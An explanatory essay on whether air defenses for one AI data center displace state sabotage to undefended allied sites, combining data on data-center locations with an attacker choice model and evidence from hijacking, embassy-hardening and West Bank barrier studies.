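# Target Displacement from Defended to Undefended AI Data Centers

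## What is target displacement, and which data centers could it affect?

Target displacement happens when defending one target leads an attacker to strike a different one. Economists call it substitution, and criminologists have argued for decades about how often it happens when police or householders make a street or house harder to rob. The question now applies to AI data centers, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run AI models, because states have begun to attack data centers. Iran hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, and Ukraine hit three that belong to Yandex, a Russian internet company, in October, as Connor Martin recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

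Suppose two countries, A and B, are both allied with the United States. Each hosts a data center of about the same size, where American chips do work for American companies. An adversary wants to set that work back and is willing to commit sabotage, which here means deliberately damaging or disrupting a site, by physical or cyber means, in peace or war. The United States sends interceptors and jamming equipment to A and nothing to B. The adversary may then drop the plan, attack A anyway and accept that most of its drones will not get through, or send the drones to B instead. In the last case, A's defenses will seem to A to have worked perfectly, but B will suffer a strike it might otherwise have escaped.

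The United States is the patron here, the state that supplies defense to allies and partners. A and B are hosts, the countries where the data centers are located, regardless of who owns them.

### Displacement, deterrence and diffusion of benefits

A strike on B counts as displacement only if it would not have happened without the interceptors at A, and nobody can observe that directly. If a strike hits B a month after the interceptors reach A, the adversary may have planned to hit both, or B may have been its first choice all along.

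An attacker can also shift without involving B. It can attack a different kind of target, such as the power plant or subsea cable that serves A's data center. It can attack the same target by another method, such as a cyberattack or a bribed technician instead of drones, or wait until A has used up its interceptors or the patron has moved them to another front. The damage from these shifts mostly stays in the country that the patron set out to protect. A shift from A to B moves the damage to a different ally, so it creates a political problem as well as a military one.

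Deterrence, in the strict sense used here, means that the adversary attacks nothing because no target is worth attacking. In ordinary speech, a missile battery "deters" attacks on the base it guards even if the adversary strikes somewhere else instead. Under the strict definition, a year without attacks in A does not show that deterrence worked until someone has also checked for attacks in B.

Diffusion of benefits, the opposite of displacement, occurs when defending A also reduces attacks on B, even though B received no defenses. This could happen if the adversary cannot tell which sites are defended and so avoids all of them, or if A's radars also cover the approach to B.

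Displacement need not be complete, and a little arithmetic (with invented numbers) shows why that matters. Say that without any shield the adversary would make ten attacks on A and two on B. The shield cuts the attacks on A to three, and those on B rise to six. Seven attacks have left A. Four of them turned up in B, and the adversary gave up the other three. The displacement rate is

D = attacks added at B ÷ attacks removed from A = 4/7, or about 57%.

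A rate of 0 means that no attacks moved, a rate of 1 means that all of them did, and a negative rate indicates diffusion of benefits. Here the total fell from twelve attacks to nine, so the shield reduced attacks overall, even though more than half of those it kept away from the defended site moved to the neighboring one.

Fewer attacks can still do more total harm if an average attack on B does much more damage than one on A, because B's site is more valuable or has no defenses at all. The shield lowers total harm as long as an attack on B does less than 1/D times the damage of an attack on A, which with these numbers is 1.75 times. The true threshold is slightly higher, because interceptors also stop part of the three attacks that still come at A. Either way, B now faces three times as many attacks as before.

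### Why an AI data center is hard to hide and hard to move

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI chips and data centers worldwide, defines an AI data center as one or more nearby buildings that share an owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI. As a rule of thumb, the buildings are less than 10 km apart. The largest AI data center Epoch AI knows of is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI. Its computers alone draw 1,246 MW, enough to power a city the size of San Diego.

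A standard rack of Nvidia chips is a little over two meters tall and uses more than 100 kW, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid past the chips and put large chillers or cooling towers outdoors, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch's analysts distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse by looking for the cooling units, a row of diesel backup generators and a substation, according to its *Methodology*. By November 2026, Epoch had used satellite images, news reports and building permits to cover sites holding an estimated 45% of the world's AI compute (the 90% confidence interval runs from 30% to 78%). A state with its own reconnaissance satellites should be able to do at least as well.

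Stargate UAE, a very large AI site under construction in Abu Dhabi, is already an example. In April 2026, Iran's armed forces issued a video with a map that they claimed showed its location, which was not public at the time. Two people familiar with the matter later confirmed a location near Al Dhafra Air Base, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

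Smaller sites are harder to identify from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how governments might verify international AI agreements, estimates that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW continuously. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit of AI compute.) Data centers well below that size use power much as large hospitals, hotels or cold-storage warehouses do, and the study finds no outward power signature that distinguishes them. It cites an estimate by Pilz and Heim that only 335 to 1,325 data centers of all kinds worldwide are above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. Some large data centers are also hard to identify. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips, though Epoch expects that design to become less viable as chips grow denser.

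Moving a data center is no easier than hiding one. In Epoch's cost model, a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks. About two thirds of the value could therefore in principle be moved by truck, but only to another building that already has power and cooling. Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, reports a bunker developer's estimates that building above ground takes a year and a half to three years, while building underground takes more than three years and costs about twice as much per square foot. Martin contrasts data centers with the B-1 bombers that the United States relocated from Britain in October 2026.

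Electricity also limits which countries could take over the work. Epoch expected American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American generation, but around 25% of Japan's, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. Those countries can host a few gigawatt-scale sites, but not a fleet the size of America's.

### Training a model and running it

A data center can be used for training or inference. In training, a great many chips work together on one computation to produce a model, often for months, and exchange results the whole time. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. Many sites do both, and so do AI companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates from reported figures that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and training.

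An attack affects serving users and training models differently. If a site that serves users goes down, the operator can often send the requests elsewhere. Amazon reported that most customers of its damaged Gulf sites had resumed work in other regions from backups or copied data. If a training run loses its cluster, it stops, and the developer can restart it from a saved copy only after finding another cluster that is large enough. In late 2025, Epoch's best guess was that companies would keep training in single data centers for about two more years, though it called this far from clear.

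Sources disagree about how freely inference can move. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026) that it is tied to geography. A signal takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 from the American East Coast, and he considers that difference decisive for users. But by Epoch's numbers, a chatbot needs about ten seconds to write a thousand words, so a tenth of a second of travel is hardly noticeable. Epoch looks right about chatbots, while Soliman's point holds for the exceptions Epoch allows, such as autonomous vehicles and AI-driven video games.

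Whether defending one data center shifts an attack to another could depend on the adversary's goal. If it wants to stop a particular training run, it has no alternative target, so defending that site may be enough to prevent the attack. But if it wants to disrupt American AI services in general, it could choose among many sites. This is an inference from how the technology works, since no one has observed a saboteur making this choice.

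### Where the compute is, and whose it is

Compute, meaning chips and the power and buildings that serve them, is mostly in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026, based on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips made in China, which leaves roughly 18% for all other countries. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace similarly reports that almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

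Counting locations gives a very different result. Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu of the University of Oxford mapped the hubs where public cloud companies offer AI chips. They found 132, including 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Twenty-four countries had hardware suited to training, and another nine had hardware only for inference. That makes 33 host countries, though The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* gives 32 for the same study. The Decoder also reports that American companies ran 87 of the hubs, so at least 61 of those were outside the United States.

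The two counts are consistent once size is considered, because a hub count gives a modest site in another country the same weight as a giant one in Texas. An adversary that only wants to hit something American has dozens of places to choose from, but one that wants to slow the training of the leading models has few worthwhile targets abroad, at least for now.

Planned data centers in the Gulf may change that. Soliman estimates that the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar plan 8 to 10 GW of AI capacity, compared with about 20 GW for all 99 sites in Epoch's database, though such plans often shrink. The largest part is a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, and Stargate UAE is its first gigawatt. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank as partners. In Saudi Arabia, the AI company HUMAIN aims for 1.9 GW by 2030,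 and an older Epoch AI table lists a 1.5 GW campus that the developer DataVolt plans at Neom. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle also run their own cloud data centers in the region.

Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But the owners often rent it to other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of the compute they use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also cautions that a machine's location does not establish who uses it. A data center can be in one country, belong to a company from a second and be used by a company from a third. About a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026 came from chips that Chinese companies used remotely, particularly in Southeast Asia, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six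 Months of AI Lead*. A Chinese planner considering sabotage in Malaysia, where Epoch tracks two large sites, would first have to check whether Chinese companies were using the target.

Responsibility for defense is also divided among several parties. The owner guards the building. Jones lists fences, vehicle barriers and blast-proof windows, all meant to protect against car bombs and smuggled explosives, and a security consultant told her that missiles had "not been the top priority". The host country normally provides air defense. Gulf governments can give data centers their own air-defense batteries or rely on the national missile defenses that cover cities and bases. Soliman expects the national approach to cost more and perhaps to let more attacks through. For the Abu Dhabi campus, Emirati officials are considering both active defense, which stops incoming attacks (interceptors, jamming),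 and hardening, which makes the site harder to damage (blast-resistant concrete, underground halls).

The patron's contribution is the hardest to assess. American troops are stationed at Al Dhafra, close to Stargate UAE, but Iran targeted the base during the war, so being near it brings danger as well as protection. Japan and most European hosts have defense treaties with the United States that promise help after an attack, but these don't guarantee interceptors near any particular data center.

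### What a patron can do

A patron that worries about displacement has three broad policies open to it:

- It can defend every allied data center that an adversary might plausibly attack.
- It can defend a few, chosen for what their loss would cost, and leave the others to their hosts.
- It can steer compute into a small number of places that it already defends, so that fewer undefended targets exist.

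There is little direct evidence for choosing among them. No published study appears to have measured displacement between data centers, and the attacks of 2026 are too few, and too bound up with wider wars, to support an estimate like the 57% in the invented example. The closest measurements come from studies of terrorism, in which researchers counted attacks after governments hardened airports, embassies and borders. Those findings apply to data centers only by analogy, because a state with missiles, satellites and its own territory to lose may not choose targets as a terrorist group does. For now, any forecast of what an adversary would do about A and B depends on a model of that adversary.

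## When does defending one site move an attack to another?

The simplest useful model of the adversary gives it the means for one attack and lets it choose the site. For each site it multiplies the chance of success, p, by the value of the damage, v, and subtracts the cost of attacking, k:

score = p × v − k

It attacks the site with the highest score. If every site scores below zero, it attacks nothing.

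Here v is the damage as the attacker values it, perhaps in months of delay to American AI work, and k is the cost in the same units. The cost covers the weapons the attacker uses and the retaliation it expects, and is assumed to be the same for every site. Since k is subtracted equally from every site's score, it affects only whether the best site is worth attacking. Which site the attacker prefers depends on the expected damage, p × v. Interceptors and hardening lower p at one site, while a credible threat to retaliate raises k everywhere.

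### Three sites

Suppose sites A, B and C are worth 10, 8 and 5, and an attack on any of them has a 0.8 chance of success. The patron then shields A, which cuts the chance of success there to 0.3. The scores depend on whether attacking is cheap (k = 3) or expensive (k = 7):

| Site | Expected damage (p × v) | Score if k = 3 | Score if k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, unshielded | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| A, shielded | 3 | 0 | −4 |
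| B | 6.4 | 3.4 | −0.6 |
| C | 4 | 1 | −3 |

When an attack has little downside for the attacker, it hits A if A has no shield, for an expected loss of 8. If A is shielded, it hits B instead, for an expected loss of 6.4. An engineer who compared attacks on A with and without interceptors would credit the shield with saving 5, because the expected damage from an attack on A falls from 8 to 3. A's own government would put the saving at 8, since nobody attacks A any more. But the patron has to count the losses of all its allies, so its saving is only 1.6, the difference between 8 and 6.4.

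When attacking has a large downside for the attacker, an unshielded A is still barely worth attacking. Once the patron shields A, the best remaining target is B, which scores −0.6, so the attacker doesn't attack. The patron saves the full 8, five times as much as before, with the same interceptors at the same site.

If k is below 6.4, the shield moves the attack to B. If k is between 6.4 and 8, the shield prevents the attack altogether. If k is above 8, A was not worth attacking even without the shield, so the patron did not need to buy interceptors.

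The shield doesn't need to be very good to move the attack. Once p at A drops below 0.64, the attacker prefers B. With k = 3, any further improvement at A then gains the patron nothing as long as B stays open, though A's operator may still want it. The gap between the best target and the second best therefore limits what the patron can gain from defending A alone.

Raising k and lowering p also work much better together than apart. With k = 3 and no shield, the patron saves nothing if it only raises k to 7, say by making retaliation more certain, because A still scores 1 and the attacker still hits it. Shielding A alone saves 1.6, while doing both saves 8.

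In this model, a displaced attack never does more expected damage than the original would have, because otherwise the attacker would have chosen B first. This result assumes that the attacker and the patron value the sites alike. Suppose the attacker values B at 8 but the patron values it at 12, perhaps because B runs services that the patron's hospitals use. Then shielding A raises the patron's expected loss from 8 to 9.6.

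### Hijackers who weigh the odds

Economists first applied this kind of reasoning to terrorism in the 1970s, and hijacking was an early case. William Landes's 1978 paper, *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, treats the hijacker as someone who compares what he expects from seizing a plane with what he expects from not seizing it. The comparison depends on his chances of being caught and imprisoned, and on the length of the sentence.

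Counting failed attempts, there were 8 hijackings of American airliners from 1961 to 1967, 124 from 1968 to 1972, and only 11 from 1973 to 1976. In January 1973 the government made airlines screen all passengers and carry-on bags for weapons, and in February the United States and Cuba agreed to extradite or punish hijackers.

Landes fitted his equations to the years before screening and used them to estimate how many hijackings would have occurred without it, holding the chance of capture at its 1972 level of 81%. He forecast 41 to 60 additional hijackings, though his closing summary gives 67 as the upper figure. He attributes a little over half of the reduction to screening itself, which stops hijackers before they board. He attributes the rest to the higher chance of capture once a hijacking has begun, to which the treaty with Cuba contributed.

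The case of the "parajackers" suggests that some hijackers did calculate like this, if slowly. In late 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in ransom, and nobody ever found him. Seventeen imitators tried the same thing and all failed, and by the end of 1972 the attempts had stopped. Landes also checked whether only the mentally ill still hijacked planes once capture was nearly certain. Courts sent 15 of 60 captured hijackers to mental institutions before 1973 and 2 of 12 afterwards. He infers that the mentally ill were no harder to deter than anyone else, but 12 people are too few to show much.

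Landes also considered whether hijacking had been a fad. If so, hijackings abroad should have fallen along with American ones whenever American enforcement got tougher. He found no significant relation between American enforcement and foreign hijackings. This has some bearing on displacement too, since hijackers deterred from hijacking American planes could have turned to foreign ones, and there is no clear sign that they did. But with only about sixty quarters of data, the test could easily have missed a modest shift.

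The larger gap in his study is that he counted only hijackings. He estimated that screening cost between $3.24 million and $9.25 million for each hijacking it deterred. This equals the cost of preventing an attack only if the would-be hijackers did nothing comparable instead. If half of them had taken hostages on the ground, preventing each attack would have cost twice as much. In terms of the three sites, Landes measured only what happened at A. According to *Economics and Terrorism*, an encyclopedia entry, later work qualified his result by showing that terrorists can often substitute one method of attack for another.

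### Choosing among countries

Todd Sandler and Harvey Lapan added alternative targets to the model in 1988. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) describes their version, in which two countries face the same terrorist group. Each country independently chooses how much to spend on protection, and its spending determines how likely an attack on its soil is to fail. The group then attacks wherever its expected payoff is highest, or attacks neither country if their combined spending has lowered those payoffs far enough.

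Protection in one country can hurt the other by sending the attack across the border, or help it by helping to ensure that no attack is worthwhile. If neither country has people or property at risk in the other, Sandler and Arce expect a race in which each spends to push the attack abroad.

The no-attack outcome is less likely with a more fanatical group, meaning one that gains more from a failed attack. Even mild fanaticism changes the three-site example. If k stays at 7 and A is shielded, but the attacker gains 4 from a failed attack on any site, perhaps in publicity or in interceptors that the defender has used up, then B scores 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 − 7 = 0.2, while A scores −1.2. Shielding A, which had deterred every attack, now moves the attack to B. A group that comes out ahead even when it fails will always attack some site, so defense can only influence which one.

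In Sandler and Arce's example, a group chooses between a business target and a tourist target. As the business target's protection improves, the chance of an attack on it gradually falls and the chance of an attack on tourists rises. The shift is gradual because nobody knows exactly how the terrorists value the two targets. The same is surely true of data centers. The switch at p = 0.64 in the earlier example is sharp only because that example assumes everyone knows the sites are worth 10 and 8.

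### Fewer attacks as well as different ones

In the example, the displacement rate is 100% when k = 3 and zero when k = 7. Rates in between arise when costs vary between attackers, or from year to year for the same attacker. *Defending Multiple Terrorist Targets* (Lee, 2013) builds a model on this idea. A terrorist group learns what an operation would cost it, and attacks the weakest of several targets only if that cost is below the damage it expects to do. The targets know the distribution of costs but not this group's own cost.

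Suppose an adversary considers attacking one of the three sites on 100 occasions, with k spread evenly from 0 to 10. Without a shield, it attacks A 80 times, whenever k is below 8. With A shielded, it attacks B 64 times, whenever k is below 6.4. The shield therefore moves 64 attacks and prevents 16, a displacement rate of 80%. The expected loss falls by 36%, compared with 20% when k is always 3.

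If B did not exist, the best alternative would be C, and the adversary would attack only on the 40 occasions when k is below 4. The rate would then be 50%. So making one target harder to attack normally shifts some attacks and prevents others, and the share it shifts depends on how good the next-best target is.

Lee also finds that when targets compete not to be the weakest, they suffer fewer attacks in total than if they coordinated their spending. They are still worse off, because the extra protection costs more than it is worth to them as a group.

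Other models rule out prevention by assumption. In *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023), a terrorist group has a fixed stock of resources to divide between two countries. It divides them so that the last unit spent in each country achieves the same amount. When country A improves its defenses, the last unit spent there achieves less, so the group moves resources to country B until the returns are equal again. The group always spends everything, because even a poor attack adds to its payoff. Defense therefore can't reduce the group's total effort, which falls only when offensive measures destroy part of the stock.

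Even so, total damage falls. Suppose the attacker has 100 drones and must send four times as many at a site to do twice the damage. Without a shield, it does best by sending 53 at A, 34 at B and 13 at C. With A shielded, it does best by sending 14 at A, 62 at B and 24 at C. It still uses all 100 drones, but less efficiently, so total expected damage drops by about a quarter, even though damage at B rises by about a third.

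Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's model thus assumes that attackers displace all of their effort, and whether that assumption fits a particular attacker depends on what else it could do with its weapons. A group that exists to carry out attacks may have no other use for its weapons. An army at war has many targets besides data centers, so it might send the drones it holds back from A to a refinery or a front line. That would still be substitution, but it would look like prevention in a count of attacks on data centers.

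*Multi-dimensional Network Security Game* (Xu and Lui, 2022) models attackers on computer networks who can hit many targets at once. Each unit of effort reduces the attacker's payoff, and total effort is limited. Depending on how effective the defense is, the attacker may concentrate on the most valuable targets or avoid the strongly protected ones. When neither the attacker nor the defender reaches its limit, the attacker's effort at one target doesn't depend on the others, so defending one target doesn't move attacks to another.

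An attack can move from one site to another only if the attacker is short of something it needs for both, such as missiles, trained people or time. In the example, an attacker that had the resources for three attacks, at a cost of 3 each, would hit all three sites if nobody shielded A, and would hit B and C whether or not the patron shielded A. A strike on B after the shield went up would therefore not be displacement.

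### What displacement requires

Defending one site moves an attack to another only if the attacker has a close substitute, a second site where the expected damage is nearly as great. How closely the second site substitutes for the first depends on the attacker's purpose as well as the size of the building. For example, a saboteur who wants to stop one particular training run has no substitute for the site running it.

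The cost of attacking also has to be low compared with the damage at the second site. Terrorists often meet this condition because they can expect to lose little from retaliation. Keohane and Zeckhauser's *Ecology of Terror Defense* points out that victims often can't find the terrorists, who may own little worth destroying. The case with k = 3 is therefore probably the better guide to their behavior. A government with territory to lose may face a much higher k.

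Attackers must also be able to see the defenses before they choose a target. Enders and Sandler write in *The Political Economy of Terrorism* that terrorists normally can, because they can look for weak spots after governments have decided what to protect. In Lee's model, diversion disappears if the group must choose without knowing how strong each target is.

The patron should therefore hide its defenses from an attacker with low costs and advertise them to one with high costs, if it can tell which it is facing. Suppose k = 3 and the patron shields A in secret. The attacker still believes that p is 0.8, so it attacks A and does an expected 3 in damage instead of 8. The secret shield saves 5, the engineer's figure, while a visible one saves only 1.6. With k = 7, a secret shield again saves 5, but a visible one saves 8 because the attacker doesn't attack either site.

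Defenses at a data center probably wouldn't stay secret for long. Missile batteries and radars are large enough for reconnaissance satellites to photograph, and the first failed attack would reveal that the site is defended. Jamming equipment might stay hidden for longer.

Finally, the attacker has to be able to redirect its means, so whether a shield deters an attack or displaces it can depend on when the shield goes up. Suppose k is again 7, but the attacker has already spent 5 of it on drones, launch sites and reconnaissance that would work equally well against any of the three sites, leaving only 2 to spend. If the patron shields A now, B scores 6.4 − 2 = 4.4, and the attacker strikes B. If the patron had shielded A before the attacker spent anything, there would have been no attack. In Lee's model, the group likewise commits to the cost first and chooses the target last, when it can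 see which is weakest.

Preparations that work against only one site have the opposite effect. If the attacker spent the 5 on bribing a guard at A, that money can't be recovered, and attacking B would still cost the full 7. The attacker might then give up, or attack A despite the shield, since A scores 3 − 2 = 1.

### Offenders tied to one opportunity

Many criminologists doubt that offenders compare targets in this way. They think an offender often responds to a particular opportunity that happens to suit his purpose and skills, and that he may stop offending, or offend less, when that opportunity is removed. Displacement is then partial and sometimes absent.

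Under this objection, the choice rule stays the same but v, the value of the other targets to this attacker, is different. If B and C were worth only 3 each to him, they would score −0.6 even with k = 3. Once the patron shielded A, the attacker would have nothing to gain anywhere, and the defense would end the threat without any rise in k.

Landes's hijackers fit the objection well. In 1969, 96% of them were trying to reach Cuba. The share fell to 25% by 1972, but until then passage to Cuba had been the main purpose of American hijackings. These hijackers could not have reached Cuba by kidnapping a diplomat instead. Other countries had such hijackings too. Fahey, a criminologist, and her colleagues examined 1,019 hijackings around the world from 1948 to 2007 and classified only 122 as terrorism. The others included hijackings for transport and for extortion. An extortionist could get a ransom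 in other ways, but a hijacker who wanted transport had no close substitute for a plane.

A fall in hijackings without an equal rise in other crimes is weak evidence about whether saboteurs would switch targets. Most of the deterred hijackers may never have wanted to do damage, so they would have had no reason to attack something else. Studies limited to terrorist attacks should be a better guide, though they cover far fewer cases.

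An attacker's skills can also tie them to a target. In the model, this lowers p at other sites but doesn't change v. The attacker can raise p by training, recruiting or buying different weapons, so this tie loosens over time, while a tie through v lasts as long as the attacker's purpose does. If a planner shields A and sees no attacks on B in the first months, they have more reason to expect that to continue when the attacker is tied to A through v than through p.

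Both kinds could occur with data centers. Malicious code written for the cooling controls at A may be useless against different equipment at B, and an employee who has agreed to open a door at A can't open one in another country. But attackers can redirect a long-range drone to B just by changing its coordinates, if B is within range.

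## Did hardening airports, embassies and borders move terrorist attacks elsewhere?

American airports began screening every passenger in January 1973, the United States strengthened its embassies later in the 1970s, and Israel started building a barrier along the West Bank in 2002. Researchers have counted terrorist attacks before and after each measure. Economists who studied airports and embassies concluded that terrorists switched to other kinds of attack, while criminologists who studied airports and the barrier found much less switching.

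### From hijackings to kidnappings

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, counted transnational terrorist attacks by method in each quarter from 1968 to 1988. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell. But terrorists carried out more assassinations, kidnappings and barricade missions, in which they seize a building and hold the people inside. When governments fortified embassies, barricade missions eventually fell and assassinations rose, probably because the fortifications didn't protect diplomats who were outside the embassy.

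Their method, vector autoregression with interventions, tries to separate a policy's effect from the rises and falls that would have happened anyway. An autoregression predicts this quarter's attacks from those of recent quarters. An intervention is an extra term that equals 0 before the policy starts and 1 afterwards. With invented numbers, the equation for hijackings might be

hijackings this quarter = 5 + 0.5 × hijackings last quarter − 4 × policy

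Without the policy, hijackings settle at 10 a quarter, because 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. In the first quarter with metal detectors there are 6, then 4, then 3, and eventually 2. The immediate effect is −4, but the long-run effect is −8, because each quiet quarter makes the next one quieter. The equation for kidnappings might be

kidnappings this quarter = 2 + 0.5 × kidnappings last quarter + 1 × policy

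Kidnappings then climb from 4 a quarter to 6. Metal detectors have removed eight attacks and added two, a displacement rate of 25%.

"Vector" means that the researcher estimates the equations for all attack types together, and each equation also includes recent counts of the other types. If a wave of violence raises both hijackings and kidnappings, those earlier counts should account for much of the increase, so that the policy term measures the sudden break. Enders and Sandler found that some attack types were substitutes, with one rising as another fell, and that others were complements, which rose and fell together.

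Their result concerns changes of method. It is good evidence that terrorists who lose one option often have another, but it doesn't show that protecting one building sends attackers to a similar building elsewhere.

A count of attacks also treats a hijacking and an assassination as equally harmful. Hijackers worldwide seized 305 planes in the five years before American screening began, and 46 people died, according to Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings were once common but are very rare today*. That is about one death for every seven hijackings. Measured by deaths alone, then, preventing seven hijackings at the price of one extra assassination would gain almost nothing. (The attacks of September 2001 showed how much worse a hijacking can be.)

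### What else changed in 1973

The policy term applies from the first quarter of 1973 onward, so it also includes the effects of any other lasting change that began in that quarter. One was the agreement that the United States and Cuba signed in February. The risk of capture was also rising. By Landes's figures, the authorities caught only 15% of American hijackers within a year in 1968, but all of them from 1973 to 1976.

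The estimated rise in kidnappings has the same weakness. If kidnapping was already about to spread in 1973 for other reasons, perhaps because groups had watched others collect large ransoms, the estimated effect of metal detectors would include some of that growth.

*Testing a Rational Choice Model* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) also isolates the effect of screening, by studying the time between hijackings. Its database covers 1,101 attempted hijackings worldwide from 1931 to 2003, according to *Modeling Risk of Future Terrorist Attacks* by START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland. New attempts became less likely once airports had metal detectors and police at passenger checkpoints. Attempts to divert planes to Cuba fell after Cuba made hijacking a crime. So both policies probably contributed to the decline that Enders and Sandler attribute to metal detectors.

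Dugan and her colleagues also found signs of contagion, since hijackings became more frequent after several had occurred close together. If hijackers imitate each other, stopping one attempt can prevent several more, and would-be imitators who never start planning have no attack to move to another target. Hijackings could then fall by much more than the number of people guards turned away, without an equal rise in other attacks.

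The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman went further and rejected the economists' conclusion. *The Situational Prevention of Terrorism* (Perry, Apel and colleagues, 2016), which both men co-wrote, lists their objections. One is that assassinating a diplomat may not suit a hijacker's skills or purpose. Another is that Enders and Sandler combined groups from all over the world, as if they were one organization that could switch from hijacking in one region to kidnapping in another. Perry and his co-authors add that hijackings of other countries' planes soon fell too, and they know of no evidence that hijackers started bombing airliners instead.

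The objection about skills is weaker for kidnapping than for bombing. Hijackers and kidnappers both take hostages and bargain over them, while someone who blows up a plane does not. Displaced hijackers may therefore have turned to kidnapping rather than bombing. The objection about combining groups is harder to answer, because a worldwide total can't show whether the people who stopped hijacking were the ones who started kidnapping.

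### Following the groups that had attacked planes

In *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, Hsu and Apel (2015) followed only terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before metal detectors were introduced. They took the groups' attacks from the Global Terrorism Database, which is based largely on news reports, and used interrupted time series, a method that compares attacks before and after a given date while allowing for the earlier pattern. They checked whether the groups had changed their methods, types of target and weapons. They found displacement toward some kinds of attack and diffusion of benefits to others.

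This is a fairer test than a worldwide total, since every group in it had shown that it would attack planes. But it leaves out any group that formed after 1973 and took up kidnapping because hijacking had become too hard. The database also begins in 1970, so it gives a baseline of at most three years before American airports began screening.

*Unstoppable?*, an earlier dissertation (Hsu, 2011), used the same database to test three protective measures and found no displacement in most cases. Its statistical models predict each series of attacks from that series' own past. Unlike Enders and Sandler's equations, they don't estimate how one type of attack responds to another, so they could miss a gradual shift between two types.

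### The West Bank barrier

A barrier is a closer match to the problem of A and B than a metal detector, because it protects some places and leaves others open. Israel built this barrier in segments at different times. It is mostly a fence with sensors, but it also includes ditches, patrol roads, checkpoints and about 40 km of concrete wall. Construction began in the second quarter of 2002, the first section was in use by early 2003, and 495 km were in use by the end of 2009.

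Perry and his co-authors obtained the Israel Security Agency's records of 17,706 attacks by Palestinians from the West Bank between 1999 and 2011. The Global Terrorism Database lists only 1,236 for the same years, even though it also includes attacks from Gaza. Researchers who rely on that database may therefore miss displacement into small attacks, such as firebombings that hurt nobody.

Suicide bombings in Israel had nearly stopped by early 2005, when the barrier was half finished. From 2002 to 2006, these bombings made up less than 5% of attacks but caused more than half of the deaths. The researchers used quarterly changes to estimate the effect of starting construction and the further effect of each addition to the barrier. The start of construction was followed by 92 fewer attacks and 54 fewer deaths a quarter on the Israeli side.

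These estimates are too large to take literally. Before construction, the Israeli side averaged 89 attacks and 17 deaths a quarter, so the estimates must describe a fall from the peak of early 2002. Violence that extreme would probably have subsided somewhat without a barrier. The long-term estimate for deaths is impossible because it implies 185 fewer deaths a quarter, nearly eleven times the earlier average. It does suggest that deaths fell and stayed low, but the raw counts already show this.

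The results also vary greatly by location. The table gives the average number of attacks per quarter before construction and the long-term effect, measured in standard deviations of those pre-construction quarterly counts. By convention, an effect of 0.8 or more is large. A dash means there were too few attacks for an estimate or that Israel had not built the barrier there.

| Segment, north to south | Israeli side: attacks before | Israeli side: effect | Palestinian side: attacks before | Palestinian side: effect |
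|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tirat Zvi to Salem | 5.5 | −1.02 | 2.2 | – |
| Salem to Elkana | 8.3 | −1.64 | 132.3 | −0.28 |
| Elkana to Ofer | 2.7 | – | 27.8 | −1.75 |
| Ofer to Minharot (Jerusalem) | 60.6 | +3.17 | 32.7 | +0.97 |
| Minharot to Mezadot | 9.5 | +0.18 | 132.3 | +0.05 |
| South of Mezadot | 2.7 | – | 0.2 | – |

Perry and colleagues tested whether attackers went around the barrier, through segments that Israel had not yet closed. They found no increase in attacks in any segment, including the one in the far south where Israel has built nothing. But that southern stretch had fewer than three attacks a quarter to begin with, and it lies near the Dead Sea, far from most of the places that terrorists wanted to reach. It was a poor substitute for the closed segments, so the lack of displacement there is not very informative.

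The terrorists might instead have attacked Israelis inside the West Bank, where they had no barrier to cross. The researchers conclude that attacks there also fell substantially, and call this a considerable diffusion of benefits. The table supports a weaker claim. Attacks on the Palestinian side fell a lot in one segment, fell slightly in another, hardly changed in a third, and rose around Jerusalem, although long-term deaths fell in all four.

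The researchers treat the Jerusalem segment of the barrier as an exception, but two thirds of the attacks on the Israeli side had taken place there before construction began. Shootings declined there, while firebombings and stabbings increased. About 250,000 Palestinians live in and around the city, many with Israeli documents that let them move freely, so the barrier did little to stop them. Checkpoints that detect guns also miss bottles of petrol.

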